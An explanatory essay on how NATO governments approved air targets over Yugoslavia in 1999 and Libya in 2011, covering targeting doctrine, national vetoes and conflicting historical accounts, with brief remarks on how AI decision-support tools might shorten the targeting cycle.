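# Political approval of air targets by NATO allies in Kosovo and Libya, and what it means for AI-assisted targeting

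## How an allied air campaign chooses its targets

In an allied air campaign, several governments lend aircraft to one military commander, and each keeps some say over what its aircraft may bomb. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) fought large campaigns of this kind over Yugoslavia in 1999 and Libya in 2011. In both, allied governments could delay, restrict or forbid strikes that commanders wanted.

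Armed forces now also use AI decision-support systems, which process data and recommend targets or actions to the people who decide. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used one to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said in March 2026 that people would always make the final decision to shoot, but that AI tools could turn hours or even days of work into seconds. The effect of this speed on a process in which governments must agree depends largely on the stage at which they are involved, and on how much of the waiting comes from them rather than from analysts, lawyers and flying schedules.

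### The two campaigns

Operation Allied Force began on 24 March 1999 and lasted 78 days. NATO wanted Yugoslav forces to end their violence in Kosovo, a mostly Albanian province of Serbia, and leave so that refugees could return. No United Nations Security Council resolution authorised the use of force. NATO's *Kosovo Air Campaign (March-June 1999)* justifies the intervention by citing the failure of diplomacy and the humanitarian emergency. The alliance had 19 members, three of which had joined less than two weeks earlier, and it expected to bomb for two days. According to GAO's *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a review by the US Congress's audit office, the United States supplied about 70 percent of the aircraft and flew over 60 percent of the sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). Britain, France, Canada and other allies flew the rest. In total, NATO flew more than 38,000 sorties,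 including 10,484 strike sorties, with no allied deaths in action. On 10 June Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw its forces and accept an international force, and NATO suspended the bombing.

The Libyan campaign had a firmer legal basis. Security Council Resolution 1973 of 17 March 2011 authorised states to use all necessary measures to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces, and American, British and French aircraft began striking two days later. NATO took command on 31 March, as Operation Unified Protector, and stopped on 31 October. All 28 members sent staff but only 12 sent aircraft, according to Phinney's *Reflections on Operation Unified Protector* (2014), an account from inside the air command. Sweden, Jordan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined from outside the alliance. Qatar and the Emirates dropped bombs, while Sweden flew only reconnaissance. Britain and France flew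 most of the strikes, according to *NATO’s Role in Ghaddafi’s Downfall* (2011), from the trade publication AIN. NATO's *Operation UNIFIED PROTECTOR Final Mission Stats* (2011) lists over 26,500 sorties, including over 9,700 strike sorties, and over 5,900 military targets destroyed. Gaddafi's government fell, and he died after his capture on 20 October.

In the Libyan figures, a strike sortie is a flight meant to identify and engage a target, whether or not the crew released a weapon. NATO aircraft flew about 45 strike sorties a day over Libya and, if NATO counted the same way in 1999, about 134 a day over Yugoslavia, a far smaller area.

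### One target through the cycle

This section uses an invented target, a fuel depot on the edge of a town. The depot supplies diesel to an armoured brigade, the town's buses and the hospital's generators. The steps below follow NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), which divides the work into six phases, from the commander's guidance to the assessment of results. Practice in 1999 was more political. GAO found that political leaders and senior commanders at first approved fixed targets one by one.

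Political approval begins before anyone picks an individual target, such as a fuel depot. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), NATO's top operational commander, proposes target sets, which are broad groups such as transport or electric power. The Military Committee, where the allies' military representatives sit, endorses them. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, then approves them and may add conditions. This category approval lets commanders choose individual targets within an approved type. The Council also approves the rules of engagement and sets the level of civilian harm that commanders may accept without asking again. If fuel depots fall outside the approved sets, a request to strike one must go back through the same chain.

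If they fall inside, an ally or a subordinate headquarters nominates the depot, and analysts build a file on it. They first record what it is, where it is, what it does, why it matters and what it looks like. Then they work out how its loss would affect the enemy's fuel supply and how the enemy would compensate. A headquarters at least one level above the campaign commander checks the quality of the intelligence. An obvious military object can pass quickly, but a complicated one, or one close to civilian buildings, needs more time and reconnaissance. The depot would take a long time to process even if no government took an interest in it.

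The legal check comes next, although legal advisers should have been involved from the start. They ask whether the depot is a military objective, and whether the expected civilian loss would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The depot serves both the brigade and the town, which makes it a dual-use object, and allies interpret the law on such objects differently. Under NATO's text, commanders who are in doubt about a normally civilian object should presume that it is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a formal reservation against that sentence because, in its view, customary law contains no such presumption. Two allies could therefore agree on every fact about the depot and still disagree about whether they may bomb it.

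Specialists then prepare the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian deaths and damage the strike may cause. NATO has no method of its own and uses the American one. Certified analysts start from the depot's position and its distance from homes, then vary the weapon, the method of attack and the hour. Choosing the weapon is therefore part of making the estimate as well as a result of it. A smaller bomb at three in the morning, when the bus drivers are at home, may bring the figure under the limit. NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), the previous edition of the doctrine, describes the result as a probability, not a certainty. Even when the figure is within the limit, both editions require the commander to judge whether the harm is justified.

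If it is, the commander can approve the depot and place it on the joint prioritized target list, which is a formal order to strike. If the estimate exceeds the commander's authority, or higher authorities have marked the depot as sensitive, political considerations enter the process a second time. The file then goes to SACEUR's headquarters, where a Target Clearance Board considers it. SACEUR can approve the strike, reject it or send it on to the Council. Only the authority that placed a restriction on a target can lift it, so a commander cannot remove a Council restriction by producing a better estimate.

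The third political check depends on which country's aircraft will fly. Each government may set its own ceiling for civilian harm, list of sensitive targets and approval procedure. A national representative in the headquarters compares the depot with those limits and refers it to the capital if it falls outside them. Under the doctrine, planners must leave time for this, and governments should declare their sensitive categories well in advance to make that possible.

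Only at this point is the depot added to the air tasking order, the daily document that assigns aircraft to targets and missions. The air headquarters produces the order in a separate cycle, which NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026) also divides into six phases. Over Libya it produced 218 orders, about one a day. The American version of this cycle allows 72 hours for deliberate planning. CSET describes that figure as decades old and thinks AI could shorten it. A government that takes a day to answer may not delay the campaign when planning takes three days, but its answer would become the longest step if planning took only a few hours.

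Approval does not oblige the crew to bomb. The crew or their controllers must still confirm that they have the right target, and must call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or if the expected harm has become excessive. Phinney describes a crew over Libya steering a laser-guided bomb away after release because a civilian had walked towards the target.

Assessment is the last step in the cycle. Assessors judge the physical damage to the depot, then its loss of function, then the effect on the enemy's whole fuel system. Destroying the depot may make no difference to the brigade if the brigade can draw on other fuel tanks. The assessors can recommend another attack, which sends the target's file through the cycle again.

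### Deliberate and dynamic targets

The depot is a deliberate target, which means that staff know about it in advance and study and approve it before they assign aircraft to it. Deliberate targets are usually fixed. A dynamic target is one that staff find or confirm too late for the normal cycle. It is often mobile, and the force strikes it at short notice, usually within the current 24 hours. A typical example is a rocket launcher that leaves a barn and starts towards a town.

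Some targets involve both deliberate and dynamic targeting. Planners may study a missile battery for weeks without knowing where it will be on a given night. NATO treats it as an "on-call" target, which it plans by the deliberate method and normally strikes by the dynamic one.

For a dynamic target, the staff follow a shorter sequence in which they find the target, fix its position, track it, clear it, engage it, exploit the result and assess it. The clearing step includes most of the checks that the depot went through over days, such as those against the rules of engagement, the restricted list and the limits on collateral damage. The law and the duty to take precautions are the same, but there is no time to send a file to a capital and wait.

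Political review therefore falls mostly on deliberate targets, partly because there is time for it. A depot will still be there in a few days, while the launcher may be gone in ten minutes. Governments are also most likely to disagree about fixed targets such as bridges, power stations, ministries and broadcasting towers, because these often serve civilians and many are in cities.

Governments take part in dynamic targeting by approving types of strikes in advance. The Council can approve a table of time-sensitive targets, meaning those that need an immediate response, and commanders may then strike whatever fits it. This advance authority to approve defined strikes without asking again is called pre-delegation. A time-sensitive target outside the approved categories has to go back to the Council, and it may well have moved by then. Software that finds mobile targets faster therefore mostly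 works within permissions that governments have already granted, whereas software that fills the list of fixed targets faster gives governments more files to read.

### Consensus and national responsibility

The Council decides by consensus, which NATO describes as members consulting, without a vote, until they reach a decision acceptable to all. The ambassadors on the Council act on instructions from their capitals, so consulting the Council means consulting every member government. The rule is more a custom than a law. The Swedish defence research agency FOI (2024) points out that the 1949 treaty does not mention it, and that some US senators proposed abolishing it in 2003, after the allies had quarrelled over Iraq.

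In that quarrel, the United States had asked NATO to start planning the defence of Turkey in case Iraq attacked it, and France, Germany and Belgium objected. The Secretary General, who chairs the Council, invoked the "silence procedure". Under this procedure, a proposal is approved unless a government opposes it in a formal letter to the Secretary General by a deadline (Congressional Research Service, 2003). All three governments sent letters. The procedure saves time only when an ally that has doubts is unwilling to object formally.

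Sources disagree about how slow consensus is in practice. NATO says the process is generally rapid, because members know each other's positions in advance. Phinney, with Libya in mind, writes that complete consensus normally limits the speed at which the alliance operates. Yet NATO moved quickly in Libya. It accepted the no-fly zone five days after the first strikes and had command of the whole air mission a week later. Phinney complains that this start left too little time to plan.

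Because the Council decides by consensus, any member can block a decision, however small its air force. According to NATO's *North Atlantic Council (NAC)*, which describes how the Council works, each country keeps "complete sovereignty and responsibility for its own decisions". Each country's domestic law still binds its forces under NATO command, and each government interprets the applicable international law for itself.

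NATO's members also remain responsible for a strike after it has been carried out. Hansen's *Libya, NATO Intervention 2011*, a teaching case in the Red Cross's online casebook, reprints an exchange between NATO and Amnesty International on this point. NATO had said that the Libyan authorities were primarily responsible for dealing with claims over civilian deaths. Amnesty replied that NATO's members still had a duty to investigate, and to compensate for any violations by their own forces. A minister who may have to explain civilian deaths to parliament or a court therefore has a reason to ask about a target before the strike, even if a NATO commander has approved it.

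Governments protect themselves mainly through national caveats and red cards. A national caveat is a standing limit on what a country's forces may do in a multinational operation, such as a ban on attacking a certain kind of target. A red card is a refusal of a particular strike or group of targets. Under current NATO doctrine, a red card binds only the forces of the government that issues it, and the commander may look for another ally willing to fly the mission. An objection in the Council, by contrast, can stop the whole alliance from taking the decision. The officer who can refuse on a government's behalf is called the red card holder. Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research project at Utrecht University, calls this officer an integral part of modern coalition operations. In 2021 NATO removed the title from its targeting doctrine but kept the power, giving it to a "national approval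 authority" who can veto the country's part in a strike.

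## How targets were approved over Yugoslavia in 1999

NATO's present doctrine sets out the steps for approving each target and the points at which governments may intervene. In 1999 the staff had to work out much of that process during the campaign. Peters, Johnson and colleagues (2001), in *European Contributions to Operation Allied Force*, write that the alliance deliberately prepared no plans for a long campaign, because General Wesley Clark, the SACEUR, and officials in Washington feared that the Council would withdraw its support for any air strikes if it had to consider one. When Yugoslavia held out, NATO ran short of approved targets and had no settled way of approving more. Lambeth (2001), in *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, writes that NATO did not have a smoothly running system for developing and reviewing targets until the 37th day of the bombing, at the end of April.

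RAND, an American research institute, published both books in the same year for the US Air Force. They largely agree on how a target moved through the military staff, but they contradict each other on how many governments then reviewed it.

### From the analysts to General Clark

The chain began at RAF Molesworth, a base in England where the US military had its Joint Analysis Center. Analysts there combined satellite pictures, drone footage and other intelligence, and sent the result each day to planners in several countries. The United States owned most of the intelligence equipment, so it proposed most of the targets that NATO hit, although other allies nominated some.

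The planners worked under Clark at SHAPE, his NATO headquarters in Belgium, and at US European Command in Stuttgart, which he ran as an American commander. They used the intelligence from Molesworth to assemble a folder on each target. They assessed each target's military value and the likely harm to civilians, and lawyers checked it against the law of armed conflict.

Tony Montgomery, the deputy legal adviser at US European Command, describes this stage in a collection of papers that Wall edited for the US Naval War College in 2002. Montgomery belonged to the group that reviewed all of the nearly 2,000 fixed targets. For each one, he could view pictures, a description of its function, an analysis of what destroying it would achieve, and any known risk to civilians. He entered a legal opinion in a spreadsheet that the whole targeting group could see. He stresses that lawyers only made recommendations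 and that the commander decided.

At first, target files moved slowly even among the staff. One group sent its work to the next by email, fax or telephone, and the next group either passed it on or returned it with changes. People lost track of which version was current and sometimes disagreed about why they wanted to attack a target. The staff then began to meet online, generally every night, using an ordinary Microsoft conferencing program on a classified network. They looked at the same target on screen and settled how the strike would produce a military effect, how much damage it might do to its surroundings, and how many civilians it might harm. Montgomery estimates that work which might once have taken a week could now take one night. The sessions saved time only in the staff's work, because the participants came from military commands in Europe and the United States.

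The damage estimate took up most of each session. Analysts used a method with four increasingly detailed tiers. They began by drawing a 1,500-foot circle around the outer boundary of the target, and if nothing inside it worried them, they stopped there. Otherwise they chose a bomb and drew a smaller circle based on what was known about its fragments. If that circle still contained something of concern, they also considered the bomb's record of accuracy and the chance of a miss. If the target was valuable enough, they could then run a computer simulation. The method did not estimate how many people would be injured or show whether the target was worth hitting. Montgomery thought the staff were nonetheless tempted to judge a target by its tier alone, and he suspected that officials wanted a number to decide by, "no matter how unscientifically reached or misunderstood".

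Approval usually came with conditions, such as the use of a certain bomb or a strike at certain hours, and a planner who changed the bomb could invalidate the approval without noticing. Each day, Montgomery therefore compared the strikes planned for the next two days, line by line, with the list of approved targets. The two usually matched. Occasionally he found a target that still lacked approval at the right level, or a bomb that pushed the estimate too high, and the staff then hurried the approval through, changed the bomb or called off the strike.

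The folders went next to the Joint Target Coordination Board. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who commanded the air forces, and Vice Admiral Daniel Murphy, who commanded the US Sixth Fleet, co-chaired it. The board vetted the nominations one last time and sent its recommendations to Admiral James Ellis in Naples.

Ellis commanded NATO's forces in southern Europe and led an American task force called Noble Anvil, which according to GAO was responsible for all NATO targeting. He reviewed every nomination and forwarded his own recommendations to Clark, but his staff were poorly equipped for the job. Most came from a naval headquarters whose peacetime work was administrative, according to some of its own officials, and few had experience running combat operations. The task force began without a proper intelligence or planning section because nobody thought a campaign expected to last a few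 days would need one.

Clark then reviewed each target himself to see whether it fell within the Council's guidelines, but he went well beyond that check. Lambeth, relying on people who sat in on the daily video conferences or watched the tapes, describes him turning to a numbered page in his binder and asking whether a building beside an aim point was an apartment block, or whether the staff could shift the aim point by 100 feet. He sometimes stopped attacks already under way. Observers could not tell whether he was passing on political pressure or using it to get his own way.

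Clark wanted more strikes on Yugoslav troops in Kosovo. *Disjointed War* (Nardulli, Perry and colleagues, 2002) describes his lasting quarrel over this with Short, who thought that hitting fixed targets would put more pressure on Slobodan Milosevic, the Yugoslav president. Short's approach needed far more political approval. Troops in the field were among the first classes of target that Clark could attack at his own discretion, while the power stations and ministries Short wanted to hit remained sensitive throughout.

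Once Clark had approved a target, it went back down to Ellis for detailed planning. An air operations group at Ramstein in Germany worked out several aim points and bomb options for each target, and the Sixth Fleet's staff did the same for cruise missiles. Even then, political authorities in the United States or NATO could withdraw or suspend the target.

Clark, Ellis, Short and Murphy were all American, and each held an American post as well as a NATO one. Their subordinates often struggled to tell whether an order was an American or a NATO one. As a result of these dual roles, a target had usually gone through an almost wholly American process before the other allied governments had a say in it.

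### Approval in Washington

Montgomery writes that a target needed both American and NATO approval before it could be attacked. Harvey Dalton, who explained the Pentagon's role in Wall's collection, says that commanders in Europe approved traditional military targets themselves. The Pentagon reviewed arms factories, the electric power grid, other critical infrastructure and anything with a high risk of civilian harm. Perhaps ten of these went to President Clinton every four or five days.

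James Baker, then legal adviser to the National Security Council, said that he and the national security adviser saw 200 to 300 of some 2,000 targets, and that the president saw fewer. Baker wanted to correct the belief that Clinton had approved them all. He also defended the review because striking some targets could have consequences that no general could take responsibility for, such as bringing down an allied government or depriving NATO of the use of a runway. Short disagreed at the same conference, saying that a president should choose broad sets of targets and leave the individual ones to officers.

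Some of the "political approval" that commanders complained about came from their own government, and an American campaign without allies would still have required at least part of it. Any estimate of how much time the alliance added therefore has to leave that part out.

### The Council's three phases

The Council did its main work before and just after the bombing began. The operational plan divided the campaign into three phases, and all 19 members had to agree before the campaign could move from one phase to the next.

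| Phase | What NATO could strike | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|
| I | Air defences and some command and control targets | Authorised the Secretary General on 30 January to begin once diplomacy had failed |
| II | Military targets in Kosovo, and Yugoslav reinforcements south of the 44th parallel | Approved the phase on 27 or 28 March |
| III | A wide range of military targets throughout Yugoslavia | Never formally approved the phase |

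The decision of 30 January was a form of pre-delegation. It let Javier Solana, the Secretary General, decide when to begin the strikes, so the Council did not have to meet again to approve the first ones on 24 March.

The sources differ on which targets Phase II covered. Peters and colleagues, relying on testimony by the US defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, limit it to targets south of the 44th parallel, which crosses Serbia south of Belgrade. Lambeth writes that Phase II opened up military targets north of that line. He is probably mistaken, because that would have allowed strikes on the capital in the first week and left little for Phase III to add. He dates the Council's approval of Phase II to 27 March, while other accounts give the 28th.

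Phase III would have meant attacks across the whole country, and some governments were not ready to approve them formally. General Klaus Naumann, the German officer who chaired NATO's Military Committee, later told the US Senate that Solana realised he would never get a formal decision. Instead, Solana listened to the Council's discussion, told the ambassadors how he interpreted it, and added, as Naumann remembered it, "I hope you all can go along with that." An ambassador who disagreed would have had to speak up. This worked much like the silence procedure, except that Solana had presented no text for anyone to oppose.

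The date is less clear. Lambeth writes that the Council gave its de facto approval on 30 March, six days into the bombing. Peters and colleagues put the expansion in mid-April, when the Council authorised Solana to approve strikes on categories of targets that belonged to Phase III. Approval may have come in two steps. By the end of the first week Clark had only about 100 approved targets, and Lambeth describes him going to the Council and getting blanket permission to strike air defences, command and control, forces in the field and their supplies. The Council may then have approved a wider list in mid-April.

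Either way, the Council had moved from approving specific targets to approving categories of targets. One example is the railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in southern Serbia, which NATO bombed on 12 April as a passenger train was crossing. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski, who opened the Naval War College conference, said that the highest American authorities had reviewed and approved that particular bridge, and that the Council had approved it "in general".

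Category approval shifted the pressure onto the staff, who now had to find enough targets to fill the categories. Clark asked for 5,000. His planners persuaded him that Serbia did not contain that many legitimate aim points, and he settled on 2,000, a goal that some of them mocked as "T2K". Clark later defended the goal as large enough to end the daily struggle over how many targets had approval. Lambeth's sources said that the staff began choosing targets because they were safely away from houses and likely to be approved, with little thought about how destroying them would affect the Yugoslav army.

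Category approval also left many targets that needed individual decisions, and politically sensitive ones still went to the American, British and French governments. Planners often could not wait for approval, so they put missions on the air tasking order without it and removed them at the last minute if it did not come. Ellis disliked this arrangement because someone might forget to remove a target, which would then stay on the order "by omission" and might be bombed. Clark sometimes telephoned Solana shortly before a strike to plead for a single target, identified by its number.

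### How many targets went up the chain

On the first night, NATO's master file held 169 targets, of which 51 were approved. Lambeth breaks the 51 down into 35 air defence targets, seven army and police facilities, seven command posts and two industrial sites, but Short remembered 90 approved targets, of which 51 were air defences. NATO got through the 51 in three nights. By June the file held more than 976 targets and filled six volumes, so the staff had developed about 800 new ones during the war, and somebody had reviewed them.

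The best figures on how many targets needed a political decision come from the Center for Naval Analyses, a research institute that works for the US Navy. According to GAO, the Center found that the commanding general, presumably Clark, approved 778 fixed targets, and that 495 of them (64 percent) also needed approval from someone above him. GAO adds that this review often took another two weeks, and that more than 150 targets were still pending when the bombing stopped.

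The 64 percent is the share of targets that went above the commander. GAO lists the American leadership, the Council and some individual allies among the places a target might go, but gives no breakdown. The count therefore doesn't distinguish a power station that would have waited two weeks for the Pentagon from a bridge that would have waited two weeks for Paris. The two-week figure is also imprecise, because "often" is not an average. GAO interviewed more than 50 people for its study, from American commands and NATO's air operations centre in Italy, and the figure describes how the wait looked to the people who were waiting.

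The totals are also hard to reconcile. Montgomery counts nearly 2,000 fixed targets that the staff reviewed, Peters and colleagues count 976 on the master file, and the Center for Naval Analyses counts 778 that the commander approved. Most likely, many nominations never reached the file and some targets on the file were never approved, but none of the sources explains how one total led to the next.

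Because governments approved targets one at a time, they could approve part of a plan and not the rest. An official at the air operations centre told GAO that planners had identified several points to hit at an oil refinery to stop its production, and had submitted all of them. They received approval for only some, so the strike did not completely disable the refinery.

Later in the campaign, the commanding general could approve a fixed target on his own authority if the strike was likely to cause fewer than 20 civilian casualties. He could also approve mobile targets. GAO notes that even at the end, commanders could approve only those fixed targets that were military in character and carried a low estimate of civilian harm. An arms depot in a wood would qualify, but a television tower would not, even if few people worked in it.

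As under NATO's present doctrine, the casualty estimate now helped to determine who would decide on a strike. A planner who lowered the estimate from 25 to 15 might avoid a two-week wait for approval, which was a good result if the estimate was sound. But the threshold also gave hurried staff a reason to prefer the lower of two plausible numbers. By Montgomery's account, the method then used to estimate damage did not itself produce a count of people.

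### The separate American tasking order

Some strikes did not appear on NATO's air tasking order. The United States used a second order for its B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft and for cruise missiles. US European Command assigned their targets, and the air operations centre at Vicenza in Italy had one targeting team for the American order and another for NATO's.

There were two reasons for this. One was secrecy. The Pentagon wanted strict control over weapons that only the United States had, and it withheld the details of hundreds of sorties because it did not trust every ally with them. There was some evidence to support this suspicion. In mid-April, cruise missiles hit two Interior Ministry buildings in Belgrade that had been full of staff 24 hours earlier but were now empty, and Clark said after the war that at least one ally had passed target information to Yugoslavia. The other reason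 was inertia. American officers had set up the command arrangements for an operation by the United States alone, and they kept them when the campaign became NATO's.

The arrangement confused the allies. Planners gave the stealth aircraft separate times and airspace, but American aircraft still appeared unexpectedly on the screens of NATO's airborne radar crews. Short recalled repeatedly having to tell allied leaders to trust him about what the American aircraft would be doing. He would have preferred to include those aircraft in some usable form on the common schedule. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Kosovo/Operation Allied Force After-Action Report* (2000) is less critical, concluding that NATO's own command structure worked well but that running American and NATO structures in parallel complicated planning and unity of command.

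The second order also limited which targets allies could object to. According to Lambeth, they could review a target on the American side only if it was politically significant or if bombing it would put nearby civilians at serious risk. A radar station in open country could therefore go from Molesworth to a B-2 without any other government seeing it. In principle, allies could still review a target such as a ministry in Belgrade, whichever aircraft was to bomb it.

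### Did all 19 governments review each target?

Peters and colleagues write that in the early weeks of the campaign, both the North Atlantic Council and each member state reviewed every target. Officers and political leaders from all 19 countries studied the aim points, the proposed bombs and the estimate of civilian casualties, and no target could go on the air tasking order without unanimous approval. After a few weeks the Council stopped reviewing targets because it was satisfied that its guidelines to General Wesley Clark gave it enough control.

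Lambeth disagrees. He writes that the 19 allies generally decided on phases and new categories of targets rather than deliberating over each new target. After 30 March, only the United States, Britain and France reviewed individual aim points. France insisted on seeing targets in Montenegro, the smaller of Yugoslavia's two republics, and all three wanted to see any target that was politically important or would put civilians at serious risk if struck.

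Neither account rests on the Council's own records. For the claim of unanimous approval, Peters and colleagues cite one *Washington Post* article of 18 April 1999. Its reporters were writing about a secret process during the war and relied on what officials chose to tell them. Lambeth's version appears in a footnote that opens by citing comments on his draft from the studies office at the headquarters of US Air Forces in Europe. Those officers had two years to check and access to people who had run the campaign. They also had no obvious motive to play down the allies' role, since American airmen were the loudest critics of targeting by committee. But they had watched the Council from outside, and the same footnote contains the doubtful statement about the 44th parallel. Peters and colleagues thank the same office for its comments on their book, so it is odd that the two accounts still differ.

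Lambeth is not quite consistent either. Elsewhere in his book he says that the discovery of leaks helped persuade NATO to change its procedure so that commanders could bomb "without consulting every NATO ally every time". This implies that they previously had to consult every ally, or at least believed they did.

The other evidence mostly supports Lambeth for the period after the first week. GAO writes that reviews above the commander often included "some individual alliance members", not all of them. Cebrowski's remark about the bridge suggests that by 12 April the Council was approving types of target and Washington was approving particular ones, although Cebrowski ran the Naval War College and was not part of the chain. The pace of approvals also supports Lambeth. Clark's list roughly doubled in the first week, from 51 to about 100, and it is hard to imagine 19 governments each studying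 aim points and bombs for 50 new targets in that time. However, NATO already had another 118 targets on file, so some governments may have looked at those before the war.

Lambeth's "only three" is too strict if it means that no other government looked closely at any target. Clark testified that most nations had their lawyers check the targets their own pilots were about to attack, and that a few pilots turned back in flight when a check failed. Peters and colleagues also mention a Dutch objection to one building in Belgrade. A government can know about a target because its own aircraft will bomb it, because an ally consults it, or because its ambassador hears the target discussed in Brussels. Newspapers may have described all of these as "review by 19 nations".

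The best-supported reading is that all 19 governments decided how far the campaign could go and what kinds of target it could include, three of them examined the sensitive targets, and those with aircraft in the campaign checked their own missions. How targets were approved between 24 and 30 March is unclear, because Lambeth makes a firm statement only about the period after that. Every member kept the right to object to a target throughout the war, and Peters and colleagues report that even the smaller ones occasionally used it.

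## How one government could stop a strike in 1999

Accounts of the campaign use the word "veto" for three different powers. A government could keep its own aircraft out of a strike. A country that lent its bases could refuse to let them be used to attack a particular target. And a few governments, France above all, could stop the whole alliance from bombing a target. Which power a government used determined whether General Short could still hit the target some other way.

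| Power | Whom a refusal bound | When it came | What the commander could do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding national aircraft | Only the refusing country's forces | After the air tasking order went out, sometimes with aircraft already flying | Give the target to another ally, or cancel if the answer came late |
| Host-country consent | Aircraft flying from that country's bases | Before the strike | Use aircraft or missiles based elsewhere |
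| Blocking a target for everyone | The whole coalition | Usually while leaders were still reviewing the target | Win the government over, change the strike or give up the target |

### Keeping national aircraft out of a strike

The clearest account of the routine is Short's talk to lawyers, *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander*. Each day he sent out the air tasking order and waited while the countries concerned asked their governments whether to accept the targets assigned to them. Many governments refused because they did not consider the target a valid military one. Short gave the target to a country with a less restrictive view of the law if the refusal came early, but cancelled the strike if the aircraft were already in the air.

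In an interview, *Short's View of the Air Campaign* (Air Force Magazine, 1999), Short described late recall messages that sometimes passed through a chain of radar aircraft and tankers before reaching the crews. The officer leading the mission then lost part of his formation and had to rethink the rest. Short blamed "one or two nations" for these recalls but did not say whether they were withdrawing their own aircraft or forbidding the strike to everyone.

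France had a standing arrangement for checking its pilots' targets. *Rapport d'information* (Quilès and Lamy, 1999), the French National Assembly's inquiry into the war, describes how General Jean-Patrick Gaviard worked beside Short at the air operations centre in Vicenza. He attended the daily briefings on the thousand or so missions that needed political authorisation, and explained the French government's position. French commanders also received each day's list of missions and could alert the chief of the defence staff in Paris. Several times France refused missions that NATO had assigned to its aircraft, sometimes because it thought the target badly chosen and sometimes because the weather or the operational conditions were wrong.

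A cancelled mission is poor evidence of a political objection. French naval aircraft were assigned 412 bombing missions, of which 88 were cancelled after take-off, but Quilès and Lamy do not say how many of those cancellations involved the French government. They note elsewhere that bad weather and the danger from air defences stopped many missions.

An early refusal probably did little harm to the campaign. Peters and colleagues point out that NATO had many fighter aircraft and relatively few approved targets, so when an ally could not fly a mission because of darkness, weather or the wrong bombs, the United States could usually take it over. It could usually have done the same when an ally objected on legal grounds, if Short heard about the objection in time.

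### Consent from the country that owns the base

Short told the same audience of lawyers that Britain controlled the targets of every American aircraft on its soil. He said "the British parliament" had to approve targets for the B-52 and B-1 bombers at Fairford and the F-15E fighters at Lakenheath.

Short almost certainly meant the prime minister. Earlier in the talk he said the British decisions were made at "Number Ten Downing Street", and later he named the prime minister as one of the people who chose targets. Parliament has several hundred members and debates in public, so it could hardly have reviewed secret target lists every day. Priest (1999) writes in *Bombing by Committee*, a *Washington Post* investigation, that Tony Blair asked for a veto over all targets for B-52s taking off from Britain. She mentions only the B-52s, so it is uncertain whether Blair also reviewed targets for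 the fighters at Lakenheath. Neither Priest nor Short cites a British document or names a target that Britain refused under this power.

A host country's refusal applied only to aircraft flying from its bases. If Britain ruled out a target for the bombers at Fairford, Short could in principle have used B-2s flying from Missouri, F-117s at Aviano in Italy or cruise missiles on ships in the Adriatic instead. This might not have helped with a sensitive target, because Blair was also one of the leaders who reviewed such targets for the whole alliance.

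The host countries' greater power was that they could withdraw the use of their airfields and airspace altogether. William Cohen, the US defense secretary, and General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reminded the Senate that the United States depended heavily on both, according to Air Force Magazine's *The NATO Way of War* (1999). Closed airspace could also lengthen missions. Quilès and Lamy report that while NATO aircraft could not cross Bosnia, a French mission from Italy took three to four hours and needed two or three mid-air refuellings. Aircraft from the French carrier in the Adriatic could do the same job in an hour and a half without refuelling.

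### Blocking a target for everyone

France's objections went further than either of these. Short complained that the French would keep their aircraft away from a target and then insist that nobody else strike it. Priest calls this veto an unwritten addition to NATO's operational plan and traces its terms to a telephone call on 3 April, the eleventh day of the bombing.

President Jacques Chirac realised how far the campaign had grown only when he saw the Yugoslav Interior Ministry in Belgrade burning. He told President Clinton that he wanted a say in all the crucial decisions, alongside Clinton and Blair. Clinton replied that target approval was already too slow. He agreed to include Chirac but proposed that the three leaders decide in advance which strikes each could veto. Chirac asked to review targets in Montenegro, and Blair asked to review the B-52 targets. All three would review strikes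 that might cause high casualties or affect large numbers of civilians, such as those on the electrical grid, the telephone system and buildings in central Belgrade.

Lambeth writes that the three governments reviewed sensitive targets from 30 March, a few days before this call. Priest's account suggests that Washington and London were already reviewing them and that France joined in. Cohen gave the Senate much the same description as Priest of the kinds of target that went to allied capitals.

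If one of the three leaders objected to a strike, Short could not go ahead by using another air force. Someone had to change that leader's mind or change the strike. The French objected to strikes in Montenegro but gave way quickly once senior Americans took up the matter. In the second week of April, Yugoslav forces began hiding helicopters and fighters in bunkers at an air base near Podgorica, the Montenegrin capital, and radars there began tracking NATO aircraft. When Clark heard that artillery in Montenegro was shelling northern Albania, he first shouted to forget the French, then told his staff to wait while he got French permission. Within hours, he and three of Clinton's most senior officials were on the telephone to Paris, and he had approval by the next morning.

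Short was more bitter about Podgorica. CBS News' *U.S. General Raps France* quotes him telling senators that "every night and every day" he had sent crews past an airfield that had missiles and interceptors but that they were not allowed to strike. If Priest is right about the approval, this cannot have been true for the whole war. But while the restriction lasted, it meant to a commander that Yugoslav forces had a refuge beside one of NATO's main routes.

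France also hesitated over the Socialist Party headquarters in Belgrade, a 23-storey building that housed television and radio studios. NATO's planners had warned the three leaders that a strike might kill 50 to 100 party and government employees and 250 civilians in nearby flats. Washington and London approved it. The French, uneasy about killing journalists, agreed reluctantly but then asked for more study on 20 April. The Americans argued that the regime was using the building as an alternative headquarters, and they supplied videotapes of nationalist broadcasts. Cruise missiles hit the building early on 21 April. France caused little of the delay. NATO had already sent aircraft to strike the building on 12 April, but an American general, Joseph Ralston, turned them around because reporters were inside.

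Priest writes that the only target France ultimately refused to let NATO strike was a bridge over the Sava in Belgrade, which NATO officers called the "Rock 'n' Roll" bridge. Scores of Serbian volunteers stood on it as human shields, and Shelton recalled that nobody thought it worth asking Paris about it.

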